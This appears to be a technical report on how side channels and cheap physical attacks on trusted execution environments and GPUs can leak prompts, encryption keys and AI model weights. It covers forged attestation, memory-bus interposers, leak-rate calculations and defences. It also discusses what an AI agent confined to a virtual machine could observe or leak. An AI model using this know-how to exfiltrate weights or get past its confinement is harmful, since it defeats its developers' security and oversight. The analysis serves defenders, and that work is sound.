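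The server designs also gave up freshness, the guarantee that memory holds the value most recently written to it. Without it, an attacker can put back an old encrypted value, which is called replay, and the processor will decrypt it as usual. Intel offers an optional mode that adds a short check value to each 64-byte piece of memory, so that the processor can detect many kinds of tampering. The check values take up space that would otherwise help correct memory errors, which makes the server less reliable, and the processor still can't detect replay. Intel's own table of protections against physical attackers lists both modes, with and without the check values, as "Partial" for confidentiality and "No" for replay.

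Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption on existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop

Four recent physical attacks on TEEs cost about $1,000 or less. Companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment, and there was some basis for this. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone recording signals on the memory bus could follow an enclave's memory accesses, because the addresses travel unencrypted. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, a figure Chuang and colleagues consider vastly overestimated.

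| Attack | Memory | Products affected | Approximate equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | $1,000 | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
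| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX, a victim's memory and forged attestation |

Current servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. The TEE.fail attack, by the same group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University as WireTap, affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6.

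WireTap and TEE.fail only record encrypted traffic. TEE.fail recovered Intel's attestation key by observing a single signing operation, on a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. On AMD's Zen 5, it extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine running OpenSSL's constant-time code. The processor was hiding the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but this doesn't affect what someone can record from the wires.

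Battering RAM and DDRop also interfere with memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects some of the processor's memory accesses, which lets an attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old copies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that this method does not work on DDR5. As a result, for almost a year the known attacks on current servers could only observe memory.

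In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made DDR5 memory discard selected writes, so that the processor continued with old data. In TDX's default mode, they used this to read a victim's memory in plaintext and then restored the original data, leaving the victim's attestation unchanged. TDX's optional mode with check values prevents this, but in both modes they could make their own malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The $159 cost covers parts for one device but not research or labour, so a first attempt would cost more.

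An attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its software. The physical access can be brief. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and DDRop needs one short visit, after which the attacker can do everything else through software. An AI agent confined to a guest has neither physical access nor control of the host's software, and even an agent that took over its host would need a person to visit the server. These attacks therefore mainly threaten weights and user data.

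### From an attestation key to the weights

None of the four teams reported extracting a model's weights, but a thief with an attestation key may not need to read them from memory. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a key service uses the signature on an attestation report to verify that the report came from genuine hardware before it releases the decryption key for the weights. A thief who steals an attestation key, which is only a few dozen bytes long, can write a report that describes the approved software, sign it and send it from an ordinary computer with no TEE. If the service accepts the report, it sends the decryption key, and the thief can decrypt any copy of the stored weights.

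The thief may not have to go near the developer's servers. Sakurai considers an attacker who extracts the key from their own machine and uses it to impersonate one in a guarded data centre. Standard attestation shows what software a machine is running but not where it is or who owns it. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor is therefore exposed to physical attacks on Intel servers anywhere in the world.

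Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an attacker can record them. TEE.fail did not recover AMD's keys, which stay in the chip's security processor. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracted the seed used to derive a chip's attestation keys. A thief with the seed should be able to calculate the key for a newer firmware version and pass an owner's check for outdated firmware. Mior and Fabricked also forged attestation reports on AMD hardware, without physical access.

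Nvidia's GPUs have their own attestation, but it depends on the processor's. A GPU's report can show that a genuine GPU has its protections switched on. The customer also needs to know that this GPU is connected to the machine that will receive their data. For that, they rely on the confidential virtual machine that passes on the report, which they trust because of the processor's attestation.

Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, they could also present a report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They tested this on two applications, one of which was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection. The researchers did not have to break the GPU's security, so stronger GPU security would not have stopped them. A developer who releases weights only after checking both reports could still send the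 decryption key to an unprotected machine.

Attested connections also have a weakness that comes from the protocol rather than a side channel. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) showed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an attacker can divert such a connection to any other server running the same software in a TEE. The protocols they studied do not verify the server's identity, so one compromised TEE anywhere could be used against all such connections. SC Media publicized the finding in July in *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

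### Does excluding physical access make sense?

The processor makers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Arm gave a similar answer about Battering RAM, according to Red Hot Cyber.

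Red Hot Cyber also reports the researchers' reply that manufacturers introduced memory encryption precisely to stop physical attacks. Schneier on Security argues that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against someone with physical access. Customers could easily have expected this protection. Wombatech (2025) collects statements by companies that use or sell TEEs, including Anthropic's statement that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". RAND's conditions for a TEE also include this protection, and none of the server TEEs in these studies meets that condition.

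The vendors are right that a processor can't replace physical security. But excluding physical attacks leaves the customer dependent on whoever controls the building. The consequences differ greatly between a developer's own site, a rented cloud and a site run by someone the developer doesn't trust.

The exclusion is reasonable in a laboratory's own building. The developer can vet the people who enter, inspect new hardware and watch the racks, as the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires for the most valuable weights. The main remaining risks are a dishonest employee and equipment tampered with before delivery. The developer's key service also has to reject machines outside the building. Sakurai's proposal does this by checking the processor's unique identifier against a certificate from the machine's owner, which adds about five milliseconds. The check works even against a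 stolen attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. A thief would need a key from one of the developer's own machines.

Large cloud providers guard their data centres, so an outsider would find it hard to reach a particular server. A criminal who breaks into the host over the internet can't carry out a physical attack, and neither can an administrator who never enters the building. A TEE still protects against these attackers better than an ordinary virtual machine does, although software attacks on confidential virtual machines can weaken that protection.

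The protection is much weaker against the provider itself. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server's motherboard, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. De Meulemeester and colleagues add tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. Checking the processor's identifier can confirm that a machine belongs to the provider, but this doesn't help if the provider or its staff are the attackers. Sakurai explicitly excludes that case. Chuang and colleagues advise users of TEEs to make sure they trust their cloud. Excluding the provider removes much of the benefit for customers who bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the cloud.

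At a foreign or untrusted site, a hostile operator who owns the building doesn't need to sneak in or hurry, can try again after a failed attempt, and can combine physical access with all the powers of a hostile host. The vendors' threat model doesn't cover this situation, and attacks costing less than $1,000 have already succeeded against every major server TEE on sale. A developer should assume that a determined operator could obtain weights sent to such a site, even if every attestation check succeeds.

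Some blockchain services already work under these conditions because they let anyone with an attested machine join. One of them, Secret Network, stored the same master key in an enclave on each participating machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted secrets from a single machine and obtained the master key, which made it possible to read the whole network's confidential data. A model installed at many sites has the same weakness. Every site holds the same weights, so a thief needs to succeed only at the site with the worst physical security.

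## GPUs and the leakage of prompts, model designs and weights

A side channel in the main processor exposes data that the processor is handling, but a running language model's weights are mostly in GPU memory. When a service starts, it copies the weights from storage into the processor's memory and from there to the GPUs, which do most of the calculation. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the weights then stay in the GPUs' memory, where they are read every time the model produces text but never changed. An H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them.

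A leak from the processor's memory therefore need not expose the weights, although it may expose prompts or the key that decrypts the stored copy. The risk to the weights is greater while the service loads the model, because all the weights pass through the processor on their way to the GPUs. It also lasts longer in services that keep part of a model in main memory to save money.

### What Nvidia's GPU protection covers

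A TEE in the main processor can't protect data in GPU memory, as Forough and colleagues point out. Nvidia therefore built a counterpart, GPU confidential computing, into its chips starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It works only with a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a set of keys, and the virtual machine encrypts data before placing it in ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. A firewall stops the host from reading this region.

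The weights are in plaintext inside the protected region because, as Jain and colleagues explain, encrypting them there would slow down every memory access. The secrecy of the weights depends on access controls and the GPU's construction. TEE.fail recorded signals on the wires to separate memory modules, whereas an H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) says that opening the package to probe it is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks.

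Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to check the rest of the design on an H100. Nvidia has published only an overview, so they pieced together the details from patents, open-source drivers and their own measurements.

| Data | What the analysis found |
|---|---|
| Weights in GPU memory | Plaintext, behind access controls |
| Weights and prompts on their way to the GPU | Probably encrypted, but closed software prevented a full check |
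| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Encrypted contents, with queue positions and sequence numbers visible to the host |
| Size of some transfers | Partly visible, because larger transfers take longer |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted in Hopper's multi-GPU mode |

The gap in the second row matters most for weights. Nvidia's CUDA driver, which moves them, is closed source. Gu and colleagues saw it fetch encryption keys and call encryption routines, but could only infer what it encrypted. They also read the GPU's control registers, as a hostile host might. With the protection switched on, 1,042 of about 4.2 million fields still returned values, and Nvidia has not documented what they all do. These findings don't show that weights leak, but they mean customers have to trust Nvidia that part of the path is protected.

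Unencrypted traffic between GPUs could expose prompts, because GPUs that share a model pass intermediate results to one another, and researchers have reconstructed text from such results. Jain and colleagues describe this traffic as encrypted on Hopper. Gu and colleagues, whose account is more specific, cite an Nvidia presentation according to which Hopper leaves it unencrypted for speed. They expected the next generation, Blackwell, to add encryption.

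The confidential virtual machine remains a weak point because it holds the weights and prompts before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises it has effectively defeated the GPU's protection as well. The GPU's protection also depends on the processor's attestation. TEE.fail used a forged processor report to make an unprotected machine pass Nvidia's attestation.

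### Prompts and answers

TDXRay exploited the step in which the main processor splits a prompt into tokens, the words and parts of words that a model works with. The next step can also leak the prompt, because the model fetches one row from a large table of numbers for each token, and an observer who knows which row it fetched can identify the token. Software for running models on personal computers usually performs this step on the main processor, even when a GPU does the rest.

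Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, exploited these fetches through the cache. Their attack used a program without special privileges that ran on the same computer as the model and never sent it a request. They tested it on models including Llama, Falcon and Gemma. The recovered answers differed from the originals by 5.2% on average, and the recovered prompts by 17.3%.

Answers are easier to recover than prompts. The model produces an answer one token at a time and feeds each token back through the table, so the observer gets them in order. It processes a prompt's tokens together, so the observer can't tell their order. Gao and colleagues trained language models to reorder the tokens and repair errors caused by noise. Some of the recovered text is therefore guesswork, which is least reliable for names and numbers.

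The attack requires the spy and the program running the model to share one copy of the model file in memory. Programs on a personal computer can do this, but cloud providers no longer let different customers share memory pages. The attack is therefore a bigger threat to someone running a private model on a laptop than to a cloud customer with a neighbour in another virtual machine. An AI agent running on that laptop outside a virtual machine could have the access the spy needs.

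A hostile host can also recover text by observing a different part of the model. A language model contains many thousands of units called neurons, and in some models most of them output zero for any given token. A zero contributes nothing to the next step, so some software saves time by skipping the corresponding weights, which vary with the token. Each neuron's weights fill at least one 4-kilobyte page of memory, so a host that tracks page activity can tell which neurons were active.

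In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) used this against five models of roughly seven or eight billion parameters (a model's weights and similar numbers), running on processors inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. They reconstructed both prompts and answers by watching just 100 neurons in the first layer. The reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures how closely two texts match, with 1 being a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%, which a customer might not notice.

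The method can still make mistakes that matter. In one example with 40 neurons, it turned a question about "19 April 1984" into one about "19 April 2001". When several tokens activate the same neurons, the method picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, which may be the wrong date.

The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights, so users of openly available models are the most exposed. Fine-tuning a model privately gave little protection. Four of the five models still scored at least 0.98 with added adjustments that the attacker did not know, although the attacker had to watch more neurons.

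SparSEEty depends on software that skips inactive neurons, so it is weaker evidence about services that don't use such software. Two of the five models naturally had few inactive neurons, so the researchers made the software ignore the smallest half of the outputs. They also simulated a service that keeps the most active half of the neurons on a GPU, where the host could not observe them. Three models remained fully readable, but the score for OPT-6.7b fell to 0.03. Running the whole model on GPUs would hide these page accesses.

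Jo and colleagues list several other ways of speeding up models that can create similar leaks. These include reusing stored computation when two prompts start with the same text, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some parts of the model for each token. With these methods, how much computation is done, or where, depends on the text, whereas a plain model does much the same computation for every token. Operators have strong reasons to adopt such shortcuts, since skipping inactive neurons alone can double a model's speed.

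### Timing another customer's GPU

Cloud customers with separate GPUs can still share the host's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, published in November 2026, tested what one customer could learn through this shared memory about a language model on another customer's GPU. The spying program repeatedly read its own data from main memory and timed each read. It needed no special privileges and never contacted the model.

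| What the spy tried to learn | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the model was generating text | 88.5% balanced accuracy in a test on new requests, where 50% is chance |
| Length of each answer | Nearly perfect ranking by length when the spy could separate the requests |
| Whether the model refused a request | 95.5% balanced accuracy for one small model; unreliable or impossible for others |
| The words of a prompt or answer | Not recovered |
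| The weights | Not recovered |

The attack had trouble separating one request from the next. On the three larger models tested, it did so successfully in only six of nine runs. Requests less than about a second apart merged into one. The near-perfect ranking came from answers whose length the researchers had set in advance. When answer length was left to the model, the correlation between estimated and true length fell from 0.99 to between 0.71 and 0.80.

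Refusals were detectable only because some models refuse in a sentence or two and otherwise answer at length. Mistral-7B answered most forbidden requests in full, so there was no difference in length to measure. Where the method works, it reveals that another customer made a request the model refused, which is personal information.

The victims were models of up to 14 billion parameters that operators had kept partly in main memory. In one case, the GPU received about 58 gigabytes of weights per second and sent back about 6 gigabytes per second of other data. Only the data sent back produces the signal. The flow of weights had almost no effect on the spy's timings, so even a service that constantly reloads its weights does not reveal them through this channel.

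The researchers also tried a standard production set-up, in which the software vLLM stores some of its working data in main memory. They could not detect any activity in four configurations, probably because the data moved in short bursts. An agent with its own GPU on a shared server could run the spy program, but it might learn nothing about a well-configured service.

### Model designs

A model's design, or architecture, leaks more easily than its weights because it determines what work the hardware does and for how long. An observer who cannot see any of the numbers being processed may still be able to tell a large layer from a small one.

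*DeepTheft* (2023) is one of many studies that used a power side channel to steal the architectures of neural networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that used power and electromagnetic signals to identify layer types, layer settings and overall architecture, including on GPUs. Jain and colleagues describe timing attacks in which another user of shared network hardware measures congestion, though these reveal only broad properties such as a model's size.

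The design of an openly available model is already public, but a leak could hurt a company that keeps its design secret, since even a partial description could save a competitor some experiments. These channels reveal only the structure of the running model, though. They would not directly expose the training data or training methods, which are a large part of what developers try to keep secret, because neither is used to produce an answer.

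### Weights

Researchers have stolen complete neural networks by recording the unencrypted traffic between a processor and its GPU. *Hermes Attack* (2020) did this on three Nvidia platforms. The main difficulty was working out Nvidia's undocumented formats and putting the pieces in order. The stolen networks were exactly as accurate as the originals. They were image classifiers, tiny compared with today's language models, but size was not the main obstacle, because the attack copied the weights directly from the traffic instead of inferring them from faint signals. Nvidia's encryption of this connection is meant to prevent such attacks, but many services run without it.

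Inferring weights inside a TEE is harder. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights from a small network by tracing which memory the network used. A network's multiplications and additions reveal little, but it also passes each neuron's total through an "activation function", and common software for this step uses memory differently depending on the total. Jo and colleagues say the attack combines page tracking and single-stepping, so it requires control of the host. They also cite work that extracted information about neural networks from visible ciphertext.

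The most direct test of whether such methods could scale up is a November 2026 study by Qaiss and colleagues, which asked how many recordings of a chip's power use an attacker would need to copy a whole trained network. The attack they studied, power analysis, compares the chip's power use with the use that each possible weight would cause. Power analysis is a well-established way to steal encryption keys, and earlier studies had used it to extract some of a network's weights, usually from the first layer or two. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements, which are far better than anyone could achieve in practice.

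| Target | Recordings needed without noise |
|---|---|
| AES encryption key | Fewer than 10 |
| Image network with 8 layers | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, an image network with 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, an image network with 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

The figures for networks are for a working copy with about the same accuracy as the original, which is what matters to a thief. An exact copy was much harder to make and could require more than 150,000 recordings even for simple networks.

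Rounding is one reason for the difficulty. Networks often use 16-bit numbers, which between 8 and 16 can only take values about 0.0078 apart. Suppose a neuron's running total is 8, and the next weight adds either 0.001 or 0.003. The chip rounds the result to 8 in both cases, so even an observer who sees the rounded total exactly cannot tell the two weights apart. The observer has to wait for other inputs that happen to reveal the difference.

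The attack also gets harder as networks get deeper. The number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights made little difference. An encryption program scrambles its data more thoroughly at each step, which gives an observer plenty of variety to compare, whereas a network that recognises animals gradually discards detail. A thousand photographs of cats differ in millions of details, but by the last layers the numbers are much alike, so the attacker has little to distinguish one possible weight from another.

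A small amount of noise could increase the number of recordings needed a hundredfold, and with realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million. Qaiss and colleagues write that full recovery of exact weights under realistic conditions "remains an open challenge". They knew of no earlier attack that had extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device, such as a camera or a drone, where the attacker can hold the hardware and take measurements for as long as they like.

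No public side-channel attack appears to have recovered the full weights of a frontier-scale model, and this evidence suggests that the published methods are not close to doing so. Language models have dozens of layers, but a trend measured on image networks may not hold for them. The result also has little bearing on attacks that expose the contents of memory, because an attacker who can read a weight directly has no rounding errors to deal with.

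Jain and colleagues demonstrated this second kind of theft on a larger scale. They used an existing technique that reads a GPU's memory through a modified driver, then worked out which parts of the copied data belonged together. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a language model, roughly 1% of a one-terabyte model. The attack read the memory directly, not through a side channel, and the GPUs did not have Nvidia's confidential computing. The attacker also knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check the result against.

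### Scrambling the weights in memory

The rebuilding worked because standard software stores a model's weights in long, orderly stretches of GPU memory. CloakLM, the defence that Jain and colleagues propose, loads the layers in a random order and scatters their pages around the GPU's memory. The model's software keeps a map of where the pages are and runs as usual. CloakLM also fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow anyone copying data.

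CloakLM added little overhead in tests. It had no measurable effect on the speed of answers from models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which would add about 18 minutes for a one-terabyte model if the delay grew in proportion to size. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. With the defence on, the researchers could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in the time that was enough to rebuild 11 gigabytes without it. In an emulation of the Hermes attack, the stolen copy of a two-way classifier did no better than guessing.

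CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system and hypervisor are sound, since anyone who controls them could read the map. It is meant for use against attackers who reach the GPU's memory or its connections from outside. Its stated goal is to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which is still short. The copy would contain every weight, though in the wrong order, and the thief could keep it until somebody found a better way to sort the pages.

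## How long it takes to leak a message, a key or a whole model

A channel that would need centuries to leak a model's weights can leak an encryption key in seconds. The basic calculation is:

time = size of the secret ÷ rate of the channel

A model of 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a trillion bytes, or one terabyte. L1TF Reloaded read about one byte per second from another guest's memory. At that rate, reading the whole model would take about 31,700 years.

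| Secret | 1 byte per second (L1TF Reloaded) | 32 bytes per second (VMScape) | 497 kilobits per second (SNPeek's covert channel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-byte key | 32 seconds | 1 second | 0.0005 seconds |
| One-page message of 3,000 characters | 50 minutes | 94 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| The model at 4 bits per parameter | 7,900 years | 250 years | 47 days |
| The model at 2 bytes per parameter | 31,700 years | 990 years | 186 days |

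Developers often store weights in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, usually with some loss of accuracy. This shrinks the example model to 250 gigabytes and cuts every leakage time by three-quarters. The theft would still take centuries at the two slower rates, but at the fastest it would take 47 days, well within the time a company might keep a model in service.

### The fastest rates need an accomplice

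The 186-day figure assumes that a program inside the confidential virtual machine is deliberately sending the weights out. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues used a malicious program of this kind in their test, so the figure doesn't estimate how long it would take to steal weights without one. To leak weights this way, someone would first have to get such a program into the virtual machine that holds them, past any check of the attested software.

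The measurement was also brief. The researchers sent 100 messages of 48 bytes without an error, and each took less than a thousandth of a second, so nobody knows whether the channel could keep up that rate for half a year.

Other covert channels are faster. *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) reports one between two cores of the same machine that carried up to 16.14 megabits per second, with an error rate of 4.54%. At that speed, leaking the one-terabyte model would take just under six days, plus the time to correct the errors. This channel also had a cooperating sender.

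When the victim is not deliberately sending data, the leak rate depends on how much its behaviour reveals. The performance-counter attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines recovered a 4,096-bit signing key in less than eight minutes, which is at least 8.5 bits per second. That rate cannot be used to estimate how long a terabyte model would take to leak, because the order of a model's multiplications and additions does not depend on its weights.

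L1TF Reloaded and VMScape read memory contents directly, so their leak rates are a better basis for estimating how long it would take to steal a model's weights, provided the attack can reach the memory that holds them.

### Allowing for errors

The times in the table assume that every bit arrives correctly. In practice, noise turns some 0s into 1s and some 1s into 0s, and the receiver can't tell which ones. A sender can add extra bits that let the receiver find and correct the errors, but these use up part of the rate. The most that a channel can reliably carry is called its capacity. For a channel with two symbols, 0 and 1, the capacity is:

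C = R(1 − H(p))

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, R is the number of symbols sent per second, and p is the probability that a symbol arrives as the wrong one. H(p) is the uncertainty that the errors create, in bits per symbol:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With no errors, H(p) is 0 and the capacity equals the full rate. If half the symbols are wrong, H(p) is 1 and the capacity is 0, because the receiver would do as well by guessing at random. The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for both symbols. When there are errors, the estimated leakage time is the size of the secret divided by C instead of R.

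*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* describes a covert channel between GPUs that had 0.5% errors at 50 bits per second and about 9% at 100 bits per second. Errors reduce the capacity to about 48 bits per second at the lower speed and 56 at the higher one, so doubling the speed increased the useful rate by less than a fifth. At 56 bits per second, leaking a 32-byte key would take about five seconds, and leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 4,500 years.

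The two-symbol formula does not fit L1TF Reloaded, which reads whole bytes, each with 256 possible values. On Google Cloud, it got about half the bytes wrong, whereas guessing would be wrong more than 99% of the time. An attacker can therefore read the same byte repeatedly and take the most common value.

Errors still slow down a leak. The web server's private key consisted of two prime numbers totalling 256 bytes, which would take just over four minutes to read at one byte per second. Hertogh and colleagues needed about 24 minutes on average, probably because they had to repeat readings. They could tell when they had the right numbers, because a number with a misread byte would almost certainly not be prime.

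### Why capacity is a poor guide for short secrets

A channel's capacity is its average rate over a very long message, so a short message can take more or less time than the capacity suggests. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, describe a channel that delivers about one bit every 17 minutes, with a quarter of the bits wrong. Its capacity works out to one reliable bit every 88 minutes. But a spy who wants to be 99% sure of the answer to a single yes-or-no question has to wait about five hours, because the most efficient error correction works only on long messages.

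A short secret can also leak through a channel with zero capacity. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) imagine a channel that instantly transmits 100 bits without error and then transmits only noise. Its capacity is zero because its average rate falls towards zero over time, yet it can leak an entire 100-bit secret. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion" that accounts for how long the message is and how accurately it has to arrive. Capacity is a suitable measure for a terabyte of weights, but the risk to a key depends on how soon the first few hundred bits get through.

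### Finding the secret

L1TF Reloaded spent about 97% of its 14.2 hours searching, because an attacker who can read any byte of a machine's memory doesn't know which bytes matter. Hertogh and colleagues configured their attack for a host with 825 gigabytes of memory, which would take about 26,000 years to read at one byte per second. The attack therefore had to use the way operating systems organise memory to locate the key. It first looked for a reference point, which it could find only by trial, and this takes longer on average when the host has more memory. It then followed the host's records from one to the next until it reached the victim, and it had to keep checking its position because misreading a single location would have sent it to the wrong place.

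SC Media reports that obtaining the disk-encryption key took 128 seconds of the 18-minute VMScape attack. At 32 bytes per second, that is exactly enough time to read 4,096 bytes, or one page of memory, so the attack may have read the whole page containing the key. SC Media also reports a success rate of 43%, so an attacker would need between two and three attempts on average.

The times in the table are therefore far too short for keys and messages, because finding them can take hours even when reading them takes seconds. Stealing weights takes centuries, so a 14-hour search makes no practical difference.

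### Stealing the key instead of the weights

At the rates of L1TF Reloaded and VMScape, a model would be obsolete long before a thief finished copying it. But the weights usually also exist as an encrypted file, as in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A thief who can get that file only needs to use the side channel to leak the 32-byte key, which is about 31 billion times smaller than the one-terabyte model.

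Getting the file requires a different kind of access. A cloud operator who stores the file already has that access, but a customer in a neighbouring guest or an agent confined to a virtual machine would have to break into the storage system or find someone who could copy the file. The file's size is not much of an obstacle for someone with access, because an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabit per second can carry a terabyte in a little over two hours, unless the developer limits outbound traffic.

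The thief also needs the right key. The web server's key that L1TF Reloaded leaked would not decrypt a file of weights. But a thief who leaks a user's message needs nothing else to read it.

### The Orange Book limits

In the 1980s, the US Defense Department set out limits for covert channels in its criteria for evaluating secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classed rates above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels slower than one bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

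| Rate | Meaning in the Orange Book | Time for a 32-byte key | Time for a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "High" above this rate | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 0.1 bits per second | Systems should be able to record use above this rate | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |

A channel at the "high" threshold would therefore be too slow for stealing the model, but one at the limit of "acceptable" would leak the key in about four minutes.

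The Defense Department intended the guideline for computers that held information at several classification levels and had users cleared for only some of it. The department assumed that such computers would always have some slow channels, and that closing them could make the computers too slow for legitimate users.

The limits apply to a channel's maximum rate when the sender and receiver cooperate. The US government's 1993 guide to covert channels told developers to estimate this rate by assuming that there was no noise, that no other programs were running and that the sender and receiver lost no time synchronizing. A spy watching an unwilling victim would normally learn much less. But the limits apply to each channel separately, and the Orange Book did not require developers to add up the rates of channels that could run at the same time, even though ten channels of one bit per second could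 together carry ten bits per second.

The 1993 guide acknowledges that the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second are "not justified based on any specific policy", and says the limit should depend on what the system holds. In one example, a system holds 10,000 classified satellite images, and a channel carrying 10,000 bits per second would leak about 18 of them an hour, or less than 0.2%. The guide considers this threat negligible, partly because anyone using the channel for that long would probably be caught.

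Its other example is a 64-bit encryption key that is valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak the key in less than 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that the key expires before a spy can obtain all of it.

Weights are even less exposed to a slow leak than the satellite images, because 0.2% of a model is of little use, while a single image can be valuable. The key to a file of weights is harder to protect than the session key because it doesn't expire after eight hours. Even at 0.002 bits per second, a 32-byte key would leak in about a day and a half. Replacing the key regularly would not help against a thief who had kept a copy of the file encrypted with the old one.

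Proctor and Neumann argued that slowness does not make a covert channel acceptable, because low rates and noise generally delay a leak without preventing it. They allowed exceptions, such as information that stops being secret before it can leak. Their objection is strong when the secret is a key or a message, but weak for a full set of weights if the leak would take 990 years. They wanted designers to remove covert channels altogether by giving each classification level its own processors.

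## Defences and what they cost

A leak through hardware requires a secret the attacker can reach and a trace they can find. It usually also requires a shared machine and a way to get the secret out. Most defences remove only one of these conditions.

### Clearing what a guest leaves behind

When a hypervisor switches a core from one guest to another, the core's caches and branch predictor still hold traces of the first guest's work. The hypervisor can clear these traces, but doing so takes time, and the next guest runs slowly until the caches and predictor have refilled.

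Amazon mostly avoids the need to clear a core's state when switching between guests. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that an ordinary guest has its cores to itself for as long as it runs. Only the cheaper "burstable" guests take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears the core's state at each switch.

The patch for VMScape, the attack on host software such as QEMU, clears the branch predictor. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel tracks whether a core has run a potentially malicious guest and clears the predictor before an ordinary host program next runs there. In an abstract reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering, VMScape's discoverers expected "minimal performance impact in common scenarios".

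In *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, Gupta (2025), an Intel engineer, measured the defence's performance overhead by sending network traffic between a guest and its host on an Intel server. For newer Intel chips, Gupta also tested a lower-overhead fix that clears only the record of recent branches.

| How the guest connects to the network | Worst loss of throughput, clearing the whole predictor | Worst loss, clearing only recent branches |
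|---|---|---|
| User-mode networking | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| Bridged networking | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| vhost, which handles traffic in the host's kernel | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The largest losses were in guests with one virtual processor, and several tests with four showed no loss. The tests do little except move data, so they are close to a worst case. An agent that spends most of its time compiling or running programs inside its guest involves the host less often and should lose less.

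Clearing a core does not prevent leaks through the last-level cache, which other cores are using at the same time, or leaks between two programs running on the same core at once.

### Keeping strangers off the same core

Simultaneous multithreading lets one core run two programs at once. Turning it off limits the core to one program at a time. Hertogh and colleagues describe the loss of performance as significant. The loss is greater for programs that often wait for data than for those that keep the core busy, because waiting leaves gaps that a second program could use.

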